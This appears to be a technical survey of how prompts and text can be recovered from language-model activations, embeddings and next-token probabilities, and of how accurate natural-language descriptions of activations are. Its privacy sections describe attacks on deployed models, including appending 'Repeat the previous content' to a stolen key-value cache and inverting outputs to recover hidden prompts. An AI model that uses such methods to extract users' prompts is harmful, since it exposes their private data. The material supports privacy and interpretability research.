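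In a vector of 4,096 numbers, random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each number has a total length of about $64\sigma$. But only the part of the noise that points from the correct candidate towards a wrong one can cause a mix-up, and that part is typically about $\sigma$. An observer who picks the closest candidate can therefore succeed even when the noise is well above the limit below which success is guaranteed.

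Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, measured this on Qwen3-8B, using activations from its fifth layer. SIPIT's score, an average of precision and recall over tokens, fell from 99.69% without noise to 90.63% with it. Their method, ActInv, searches for all the tokens at once and did about equally well in a sixth of the time. Because SIPIT was so slow, they tested it only on the first tenth of each prompt, about four tokens on average.

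The raw amount of noise is a poor measure of privacy because the same amount can protect one model and not another. When Fan and colleagues raised the noise level from 0.1 to 1, ActInv's precision on general questions fell from 94.5% to 3.6% for Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 95.6% to 78.7% for Falcon3-1B. *DeepInvert* (2026) offers an explanation based on two other models. Activation values had an average size of 0.37 in LLaMA3-8B but only 0.08 in Qwen3.5-27B, so noise with an average size of 0.06 was minor for LLaMA3-8B but nearly as large as the activations themselves for Qwen3.5-27B.

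Rounding can also cause errors, depending on what is rounded. The 4-bit models in the SIPIT experiments had rounded weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which still gives different prompts different vectors. If the same 4-bit model produced both the saved activations and the candidates' activations, the correct candidate matched exactly, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about how SIPIT handles noise.

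Rounding the activations themselves moves them onto a grid, where two vectors can land on the same point. Von Strauss tested this with a pool of 100,000 texts. With 8 bits per number, he found no collisions. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had identical vectors, mostly in the deeper layers. He proved that collisions can't occur if the spacing of the grid is less than

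$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest distance between the original vectors and $d$ is the number of coordinates. For this model $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so the grid must be quite fine. He also used one grid for the whole layer, which a few very large values can make coarser than necessary. A better rounding method might avoid the collisions even at 4 bits.

### Deeper layers, longer prompts and larger models

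A deep layer seems safer because its activations have passed through more computation. In Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, the results depend strongly on depth. The researchers searched for all tokens at once, using gradients, and tried to recover 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens from Llama-2-7B:

| Layer (of 32) | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 score for tokens |
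|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

They used a simpler search for layer 2 than for the deeper layers, where that search fails because its gradients become enormous. The drop with depth is therefore partly due to the method. SIPIT, tested on GPT-2 with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, took only slightly longer in deep layers than in early ones. Unlike a search over the whole prompt, checking one token at a time against the activations keeps errors from accumulating.

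For long prompts, measured success depends as much on the metric as on the method. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 score of 86.88. They recovered none of their long prompts exactly, because a few wrong tokens are enough to prevent an exact match. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, found a similar gap in GPT-2, where an attack recovered 94.20% of tokens but only 13.71% of whole documents. If errors were independent, 94.20% accuracy would leave about 14% of 33-token texts without an error. A medical history with one word in seventeen wrong is still hardly more private than an exact copy.

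Von Strauss reports that the vectors of long prompts are more sensitive to compression, but his result is weak evidence that long prompts are harder to tell apart. He divided the distance between two prompts' last-token vectors by the number of positions at which the prompts differed, and this ratio shrank as prompts became longer. Unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so doubling their length roughly doubles the divisor. The distances themselves, relative to the vectors' size, stayed fairly stable.

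Inputs don't seem to be harder to recover from larger models. Fan and colleagues ran ActInv on Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters and Falcon3 models with up to 10 billion. Their prompts averaged 36 tokens for general questions and 112 for medical ones. Recall for Qwen3-30B was about 99.5% on both. On the general questions, recall for Falcon3 rose from 92% in the smallest model to 99% in the largest.

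These activations came from the fifth layer, close to the input. When the researchers set the smaller half of the numbers in each activation to zero, recall for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions fell from 99% after two layers to 70% after seven. High scores near the input therefore don't show that ActInv would work as well on damaged activations from the middle of a large model.

### One vector and all the vectors

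The theorem applies even to the last token's vector alone, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from only that vector. An observer with nothing else would have to guess the entire prompt before checking any of it, and a 20-token prompt has $10^{90}$ possibilities. In practice, observers can recover much less of the text from one vector than from the vectors at every token.

For long prompts, even uniqueness depends on treating the numbers as infinitely precise. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that a transformer with limited precision can distinguish only a limited number of inputs of a given length. A rough count shows where this begins to matter. A vector in Mistral-7B has 4,096 numbers, and at 16 bits each it holds 65,536 bits. Choosing one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, and

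$$\frac{65{,}536}{\log_2 32{,}000} \approx 4{,}380.$$

Some different prompts of 4,400 tokens must therefore have the same stored last-token vector. Nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, so ordinary texts may still all have different vectors. This limit doesn't apply to the vectors at all positions taken together, because each new token adds another 65,536 bits.

SIPIT also needs the model's weights, at least up to the layer in question. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Dong and colleagues point out that many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and that an attacker can identify the public model from the activations and use its weights instead. If there is no such public model, an attacker who can run their own texts through the private one can train a second model to translate activations back into text. This approach reached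 a token F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Unlike SIPIT, it works best when the attacker's texts resemble the victim's.

### Privacy of stored activations

Companies have practical reasons to store or send activations. In split inference, a phone runs the first few layers of a model and sends the results to a server, which runs the rest. The user's words never leave the phone, but the server receives a vector for every token and may also have the model's weights. ActInv recovered nearly all of the input in this setting.

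Most services also keep a key-value cache, which stores vectors that the attention modules computed for earlier tokens so the model needn't recompute them. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to recover a prompt from this cache. An attacker can calculate backwards through known weights, or compare the cache with the caches of candidate texts, much as SIPIT does with activations. They can also add an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to a stolen cache and have the model write out the text. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), earlier work found that the cache of a single layer is enough to recover the prompt.

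Ordinary noise is a poor defence because enough of it to hide the prompt also tends to ruin the answer. Fan and colleagues instead calculate a disturbance that disrupts reconstruction as much as possible while changing the model's output as little as possible. In their example, the prompt was a question about why some people enjoy being scared. At the strongest setting, the ActInv attack recovered gibberish, but the model still gave a sensible answer about fear. The activations must therefore still have contained the question's subject, even though this attack could no longer recover its words.

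Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection law should treat activations like the prompts they came from. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning applies to training data, not to the activations a model computes from a user's prompt. Their argument isn't a court ruling, but the technical case for it is strong when a company keeps the activations at every position. If the company deletes a prompt but keeps those activations, anyone who has them and the model's weights may be able to recover the prompt.

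The case is weaker for a monitoring system that keeps only a probe's score or one average vector per text. SIPIT can't run on either, and the theorem covers the last token's vector, not an average. Politis and Pappas recommend that anyone making a privacy claim specify what the attacker has, which texts they tested and how they scored recovery. By that standard, "we store only activations" is incomplete as a privacy claim because it leaves out how many positions the company stores, from which layer, at what precision, and who has access to the weights.

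## Which tokens can be read from a single activation?

An observer with only one activation can't run Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT, which needs the activations at every position. They can still recover some tokens, mainly those near the activation's position. The activation may hold a record of the tokens up to that position, because the model has already processed them. Any later token recovered from it is a prediction, because the model hasn't processed that token yet. Such predictions are most useful when the model is writing the text itself, because they indicate what it will write.

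### The next token

To predict the next token, a model rescales the vector from its last layer and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same step to the vectors from earlier layers. This method is called the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

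In the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers, the guesses from the first few layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind, and by the middle of the model the final answer was usually among the top candidates. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and the guess from deeper layers was "oregressive".

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens works less well on some other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just processed, so an observer could mistake a record of the input for a prediction. The lens also gave some tokens systematically more probability than the model's final output did.

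These problems arise because the output matrix fits only the last layer, and earlier layers can represent the same information in different directions. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained the correction to minimise the difference between the lens's probabilities $q_\ell$ and the model's final probabilities $p$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

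$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens across the models they tested, and with much less bias. In both the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, its predictions improved with depth.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, so it estimates the model's prediction rather than the actual next token. If the text continues in a way the model doesn't expect, even a perfect tuned lens will get the next token wrong.

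### Later tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read tokens up to four positions ahead from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They asked whether the vector at "in" already contains "York" and "City" as well as "New".

One of their methods is a linear map from that vector to the final-layer vector at a later position, which the output matrix then turns into a token. Another method transplants the vector. The researchers ran the model on an unrelated prompt, replaced the vector at its last token with the one from "in", and let the model continue. Ordinary prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", gave poor results for the second token ahead. A prompt made of ten vectors, which the researchers trained for the purpose, did much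 better. The best results in *Future Lens* for any layer were:

| Token ahead | Linear map | Transplant with trained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 2nd | 29.2% | 48.4% |
| 3rd | 19.0% | 43.7% |
| 4th | 15.8% | 46.9% |

Accuracy in the right-hand column changes little after the second token, but some of that accuracy must come from the actual tokens in between, which the transplant method also receives. When it predicts the fourth token, for example, it is given the first three. The linear map has only the vector, so its results better measure how quickly the information declines with distance. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens got the second token right 20.1% of the time.

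All these figures are probably somewhat high for ordinary text, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The trained prompt also did much better when the model's confidence in its next token was high. It found the second token in 95% of cases where that confidence was at least 90%, but in only 26% of cases where it was below 30%.

The best layer to read from depends on how far ahead the token is. Accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer, but with the trained prompt, accuracy for the second token was highest at layer 14, halfway through the model. An observer who stores only the last layer's activations may therefore lose some information about later tokens.

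Newer studies have probed for tokens further ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families as they continued passages of general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies, even though a prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used the same top-five measure on models' written reasoning. Its last-layer probes were right more than half the time for the next two tokens, but their accuracy declined after that. They could predict tokens further ahead only in tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern.

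Rhyming couplets are an exception to the eight-token limit. Ma and Rui had models complete couplets, such as one whose first line ends in "fright". Probes on the vector at the line break could often predict the last word of the second line, even though it was eight tokens away on average. In Gemma-3 models, probes did better at the line break than at the next position, and the gap grew from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

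However, the probes may not have found a plan. If a vector contains a record of the earlier word "fright", a probe could predict "night" from that alone. To test this, Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, hardly any did, so those models still took the rhyme from the first line's last word.

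The general content of upcoming text may be available earlier than its exact words. *ParaScopes* (2025) decoded information about whole upcoming paragraphs from small models such as Llama 3.2 3B, and recovered about as much as five or more tokens of the future text would provide.

### The current token

Before the first layer, the vector at a position is the starting vector of the token there, so the token can be looked up in the model's table of starting vectors. The token becomes harder to find as the layers add their output. Using the logit lens on GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw the input token fall sharply in rank after a single layer, often to the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens. But the logit lens can only find a token in the direction the model uses to output it, while a probe trained to identify the current token can use any direction.

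Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained such probes for every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They also trained probes to predict the next token and each of the three tokens before the current one. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, while accuracy for the next token rose. They published these results as curves, without exact figures for each layer.

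The probes' accuracy fell much more steeply at the last token of multi-token words and names. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At "astern", the probes for the current and previous tokens lost most of their accuracy within the early layers. The same happened at "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at "Star".

Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They suggest that the early layers replace the pieces with a representation of the whole word, since "astern" by itself gives no useful information about "northeastern". The last token is the natural place for this because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. At "Star", the model can't yet distinguish a text about a film from one about astronomy.

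*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measured how quickly models put words together. It split words that are normally a single token into several pieces, then checked at which layer the vector at the last piece contained enough information to recover the model's usual representation of the word. By its measure, the process was 80% complete after layer 2 for two-piece words and after layer 6 for six-piece words. It also took longer when the piece that distinguished two words was farther from the end. For three-piece words, the model needed three layers to reach 80% when the words differed only in the middle piece, and five when they differed in the first. This timing fits the early drop in the probes' accuracy.

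A shortage of names in the training data for Feucht and colleagues' probes probably doesn't explain the drop on the last tokens of names, because it would have caused similar trouble on the first and middle tokens, where the drop was much smaller. Erasure is too irregular to give a reliable list of the model's words. The researchers searched 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that showed strong erasure in Llama-2-7b and found roughly 1,800, of which about 45% were multi-token words or names. The search missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles.

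By the injectivity theorem, two texts that differ in the current token still have different vectors, so "erasure" is also too strong a word if it suggests that the information is gone. An observer who recognised the representation of "northeastern" could tokenize the word and find that its last token is "astern". The linear probe fails because it has to predict that token directly from the vector.

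### Earlier tokens

The previous token is often easy to read. At single-token names, Feucht and colleagues' probes identified the token before the name with nearly 100% accuracy. But a vector can hold only a limited amount of information in easily readable directions, and the model also uses the vector to predict the next token. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) studied modified transformers that keep a separate vector for each purpose. At the top layer, one vector contained the previous token and the other contained the next token.

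Models do use tokens from much further back, but they don't have to copy them into every later vector, because attention can fetch them from their original positions. When *Which State Should Prediction Read?* restricted an ordinary transformer to the nearest 64 positions, the model's loss rose by 0.36, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%. An observer with a single vector can't go back to earlier positions and has only what attention has already brought to that vector, which is mostly what the model needs there. Consistent with this, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the further back a block of text was, the less information it shared with the vector used for the next prediction.

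To recover as much of a passage as possible from its last token, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a small network that converts the vector into a form that another language model can take as input. The second model then writes out the passage. Activation oracles, some of whose training consists of predicting nearby tokens, work in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on 16-token fragments of Wikipedia articles, always with Llama-3.1-8B as the second model:

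| Model that produced the vector | Best layer | Overlap in single words | Overlap in word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure overlap in single words and in pairs of neighbouring words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Roughly half the words were correct, but far fewer of the pairs were. Using a larger model to write out the text didn't help. With vectors from layer 10 of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.51 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.52.

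Recovery was strong for passages shorter than 16 tokens and got worse for longer ones, although the recovered text kept the general meaning relatively well. Some of the correct words are probably ones like "the" and "of", which a language model can supply without the vector. ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so it doesn't show whether the correct words come mainly from the end of the passage. Feucht and colleagues' probes measure recovery by distance, but only up to three tokens back.

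The size of the vector doesn't limit recovery from passages this short. *Memory Tokens* (2025) adjusted a single input vector until an unchanged model, given only that vector, reproduced a chosen text word by word. That vector was optimised to make the model reproduce the text, whereas ordinary training optimises activations for prediction.

### Vectors trained to represent a whole passage

Developers train text-embedding models to represent a whole passage in one vector, called an embedding. Search systems store embeddings in large databases. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker can often recover the text from them. The attacker looks for the text $x$ whose embedding $\phi(x)$ points most nearly in the same direction as the stored embedding $e$:

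$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \cos\big(\phi(x), e\big).$$

An attacker cannot try every possible text, so a trained network produces a first guess. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the result with the stored vector. A second network uses the difference to correct the text, and the process repeats. The attacker must be able to run the embedding model but does not need its weights.

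On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with a model called GTR-base, the first guess got about two thirds of the tokens right but never matched a whole passage. After 20 corrections, 40% of the passages were exactly right. With 50 corrections and several candidates kept at each step, 92% were. Longer passages were much harder to recover. For an OpenAI embedding model, the same procedure recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those of about 81 tokens. In clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the notes exactly.

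Rep2Text makes a single attempt, so it is most fairly compared with the first guess. That guess had an overlap of about 0.67 on 32 tokens, higher than Rep2Text achieved on 16, which suggests that words are easier to recover from an embedding than from a last-token activation. But most of the exact matches came from checking and correcting guesses. An observer with access to the language model could try the same with a last-token activation, so half the words is not an upper limit on what can be recovered.

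Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial models, with at most five corrections and texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters, depended heavily on the kind of text:

| Kind of text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 24.5% |
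| The same instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% |

The networks may have done well on health questions because many follow a formula, such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes didn't test their networks without the embedding, so it's unclear how much the networks could have guessed. Code may be harder because one wrong bracket prevents an exact match and the networks were trained on web passages in ordinary prose.

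### Recovery from next-token probabilities

Some companies don't release activations but do let customers see the probabilities of possible next tokens. These probabilities reveal nearly the same thing. Let $h$ be the last layer's vector after rescaling, and let $w_i$ be the row of the output matrix for token $i$. The probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{w_i \cdot h}$, so for any two tokens

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h.$$

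Each pair of probabilities gives one linear equation for $h$. If a model has 4,096 numbers per vector and its output matrix is known, 4,097 well-chosen probabilities are enough to calculate $h$. Without the matrix, they still determine $h$ up to an unknown linear transformation, which a trained network can learn to account for.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this result to recover hidden prompts. They collected the model's next-token probabilities at each token of its answer and trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from them. On prompts asking Llama 2 Chat for code, their method recovered 60% exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

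The 60% figure comes from many activations, however. The researchers trained the network on 32 tokens of the answer and tested it on 64. A single set of probabilities, which is equivalent to one last-layer activation, gave much lower scores:

| Prompts to Llama 2 Chat | One set of probabilities | 64 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 3.2% | 60.5% |
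| Conversations with an AI assistant | 1.5% | 13.0% |

The additional sets help because answers tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable when the model wrote "fear". Recovery was much less accurate for system messages, the hidden instructions that companies put before a user's text. Nazir and colleagues think this is because developers train models not to reveal these messages.

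Even with a single set, the reconstructed code requests had a token F1 of 68, although only 3.2% were exactly right. An observer who has trained on similar prompts can thus recover much of a short prompt's wording from a last-layer activation.

### An error message read at its last token

Suppose an observer has one vector, from the word "defined" at the end of the error message:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
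  File "shop.py", line 12, in total
NameError: name 'price' is not defined
```

No study appears to have measured which details of such a message can be recovered from its final token, so the following is an illustration based on the results above. The distances are approximate because they depend on the tokenizer.

| Detail | Tokens back | Most promising method | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
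| Exception type, `NameError` | 8–9 | Classifier trained on labelled error messages | Correct |
| Line number, 12 | 14 | Testing guesses with the model | Correct if the rest of the message is known |
| File name, `shop.py` | 17–18 | Testing guesses with the model | Correct only if it is among the guesses |

The tuned lens would probably predict a line break, and probes that reach three tokens back would recover only "not", "is" and a quotation mark, so neither would identify the three details.

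The exception type is the easiest to identify because the end of the message implies it. Python uses the wording "name ... is not defined" for a `NameError`, so a classifier could infer the type from those words without detecting any trace of the earlier token. Such a classifier would fail if someone changed `NameError` to `TypeError` and left the rest of the message the same.

The wording doesn't help an observer guess the line number or the file name, and the model can finish the sentence without them. A method like Rep2Text would probably produce a plausible traceback with a common file name and an invented number. An observer who has the model's weights and knows all the text except the line number could run the message with every number from 1 to 1,000 and compare each vector at "defined" with the original. With an exact activation, only the correct number should match. If they also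 had to find the file name among 10,000 candidates, they would need up to ten million runs.

If the model then explained the error, its answer might begin by mentioning line 12 of `shop.py`. The tuned lens could read "12" as the next token just before the model wrote it.

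## How accurate are natural-language descriptions of activations?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe a text from a single activation, even when an observer can't recover the text word for word. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. Another language model, given only the descriptions, correctly answered about four in five questions about the texts' topic, tone and grammar. But the texts supported fewer than a quarter of the claims in the descriptions.

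### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with three copies of one language model. One copy supplies the activations and doesn't change. Another becomes the describing model, which turns an activation into text. The last becomes the rebuilding model, which tries to turn the text back into the activation. (The researchers call these two the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor.)

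The describing model receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's starting vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the model then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time. The rebuilding model keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. In the NLAs for Claude, that layer was usually about two thirds of the way through the model. The rebuilding model processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and constant convert the vector at the prompt's last token into an estimate of the original activation.

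If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the guess, training aims to minimise the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

With both vectors scaled to length one, the error for a single activation is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The error is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles.

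The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they removed 60% to 80% of the error that the constant guess makes. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, FVE compares vectors, not claims. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be false.

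An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense about an activation, because it has never received one in place of a token's starting vector. Training therefore starts with a supervised stage. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe each truncated text. They trained the describing model to produce Claude's description from the activation at the cutoff, and the rebuilding model to produce the activation from the description. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

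Reinforcement learning then improves the reconstruction. The describing model writes several descriptions $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the same activation, and each earns a reward equal to minus its error, $r_i = -\lVert h - \hat h(z_i)\rVert^2$. For the open models, the researchers used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

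Descriptions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. Meanwhile, the rebuilding model learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. A penalty for straying too far from the describing model's initial writing style also helps keep the text legible. Training takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

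### How the supervised start shapes the descriptions

Claude wrote its descriptions in response to a prompt for the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. The suggested types of feature include the text's style and register, and "Domain/genre signals", with a medical case history in a standard format as the example. The describing model therefore learns to mention genre before it receives any reward for reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persisted through the later training. The habit of mentioning genre may persist too.

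Frequent mentions of genre are thus only weak evidence that genre is prominent in the activation. But the prompt doesn't explain why the genre is right, because a model that tends to name genres could just as easily name the wrong one.

The same prompt encourages Claude to be specific and to include examples from the text. Claude can copy these directly, but the describing model has only one vector, so it may learn to write names and quotations even when the vector doesn't determine them. That would explain why so many are invented.

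Denamganaï reports an experiment that tested how much the supervised start matters by training an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. This NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normally trained one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. Reinforcement learning evidently did little to replace false claims with true ones. The accuracy of a normal NLA's descriptions must therefore depend heavily on the truthful descriptions used at the start, and a high FVE can't confirm that the descriptions are accurate.

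### Themes, names and quotations

To measure accuracy, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text similar to a model's training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the checkable claims in each description, classified them by how specific they were, and compared them with the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims that named people or sources, or gave quotations.

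One of the texts was about Korean historical records. The NLA made the thematic claim that it concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, and the more specific claim that it mentioned Jungjong, a Korean historical figure. The NLA also claimed, falsely, that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's royal annals. False claims were usually related to the text in this way. An observer who believed this one would be wrong about the source but right about the country, the dynasty and the subject.

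Similar errors appear in Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), which presents an independently developed version of the method. For a text about a girl named Alice and some apples, the describing model called her Sarah at one token. At another, it wrote "he" instead of "she" and suggested 5, 6 or 10 apples, all wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several tokens. They applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token's activation had also appeared at earlier positions. Part of the correlation may arise because general claims are more often true than specific ones and also recur more, since a text's theme stays the same from one token to the next. Repetition would be more useful if it also distinguished correct names from incorrect ones.

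The rebuilding model could also be used to check claims, since deleting a claim that reflects something in the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the differences were too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

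Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims. In its example of an error, the NLA produced the quotation "Wearing my white jacket" for a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, though the couplet doesn't mention a jacket. Such invented details are easy to catch with the original text, but not from the activation alone.

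### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions separately. To test usefulness, they gave a judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only the description and a multiple-choice question. The twelve kinds of question covered topic, sentiment, tense, language, whether a certain name occurred and similar matters, with 112 texts for each kind. In another test, the judge picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. To check truth, they gave the judge both the text and the description. The judge split the description into claims and looked for support for each one, skipping predictions of later text and claims about the model's internal computation.

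| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

These results are compatible because one correct claim can be enough to answer a question, while every invented detail counts as an error. One text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man with the stage name Jonn Hart. The description of the activations contained several invented names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. A reader of the description would get the man's name wrong but correctly infer that the text gives someone's real name.

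The questions were also fairly easy. Most concerned broad properties, and some had only two options, so guessing alone would get a fair number right. Picking the correct continuation from ten candidates is even easier if the nine wrong ones are about other subjects, because knowing the topic is then enough.

The two larger models had a smaller share of unsupported claims, but they also differ from the smaller ones in other ways. The best comparison is between the two Gemma models, where the share was 83.1% for the smaller model and 76.3% for the larger. Even at the lower rate, seven or eight of every ten checkable claims about the text would be unsupported.

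### Telling closely matched texts apart

A description that contained only the topic could still do well on many of these questions. To test for more, Lek and colleagues paired texts that share most of their words but differ in the answer to one question. Their illustration is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question of who lent the book. The judge answered each question twice, once with the description of the right text and once with the description of its partner. If $y$ is the correct answer, the score is

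$$\log \frac{p(y \mid \text{description of the right text})}{p(y \mid \text{description of its partner})}.$$

A description that conveyed only that someone had lent a book would fit both texts equally well and score 0. If the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 0.8 with the right description and 0.3 with the other, the score would be $\log(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$.

The researchers used 658 such pairs and trained their own NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus. The average score was 0.6 to 1.1 after the supervised stage and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The descriptions therefore contain information beyond the topic.

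Most of the increase, however, came from the partner's description misleading the judge more strongly. How much the right description helps is easier to interpret. Without any description, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 50%. The gain from the right description was 0.19 to 0.29 after the supervised stage and 0.31 to 0.49 later on. Since

$$0.5 \times e^{0.31} \approx 0.68 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times e^{0.49} \approx 0.82,$$

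the typical probability of the correct answer rose from between 60% and 67% to between 68% and 82%. Details thus come through often enough to help, but not reliably.

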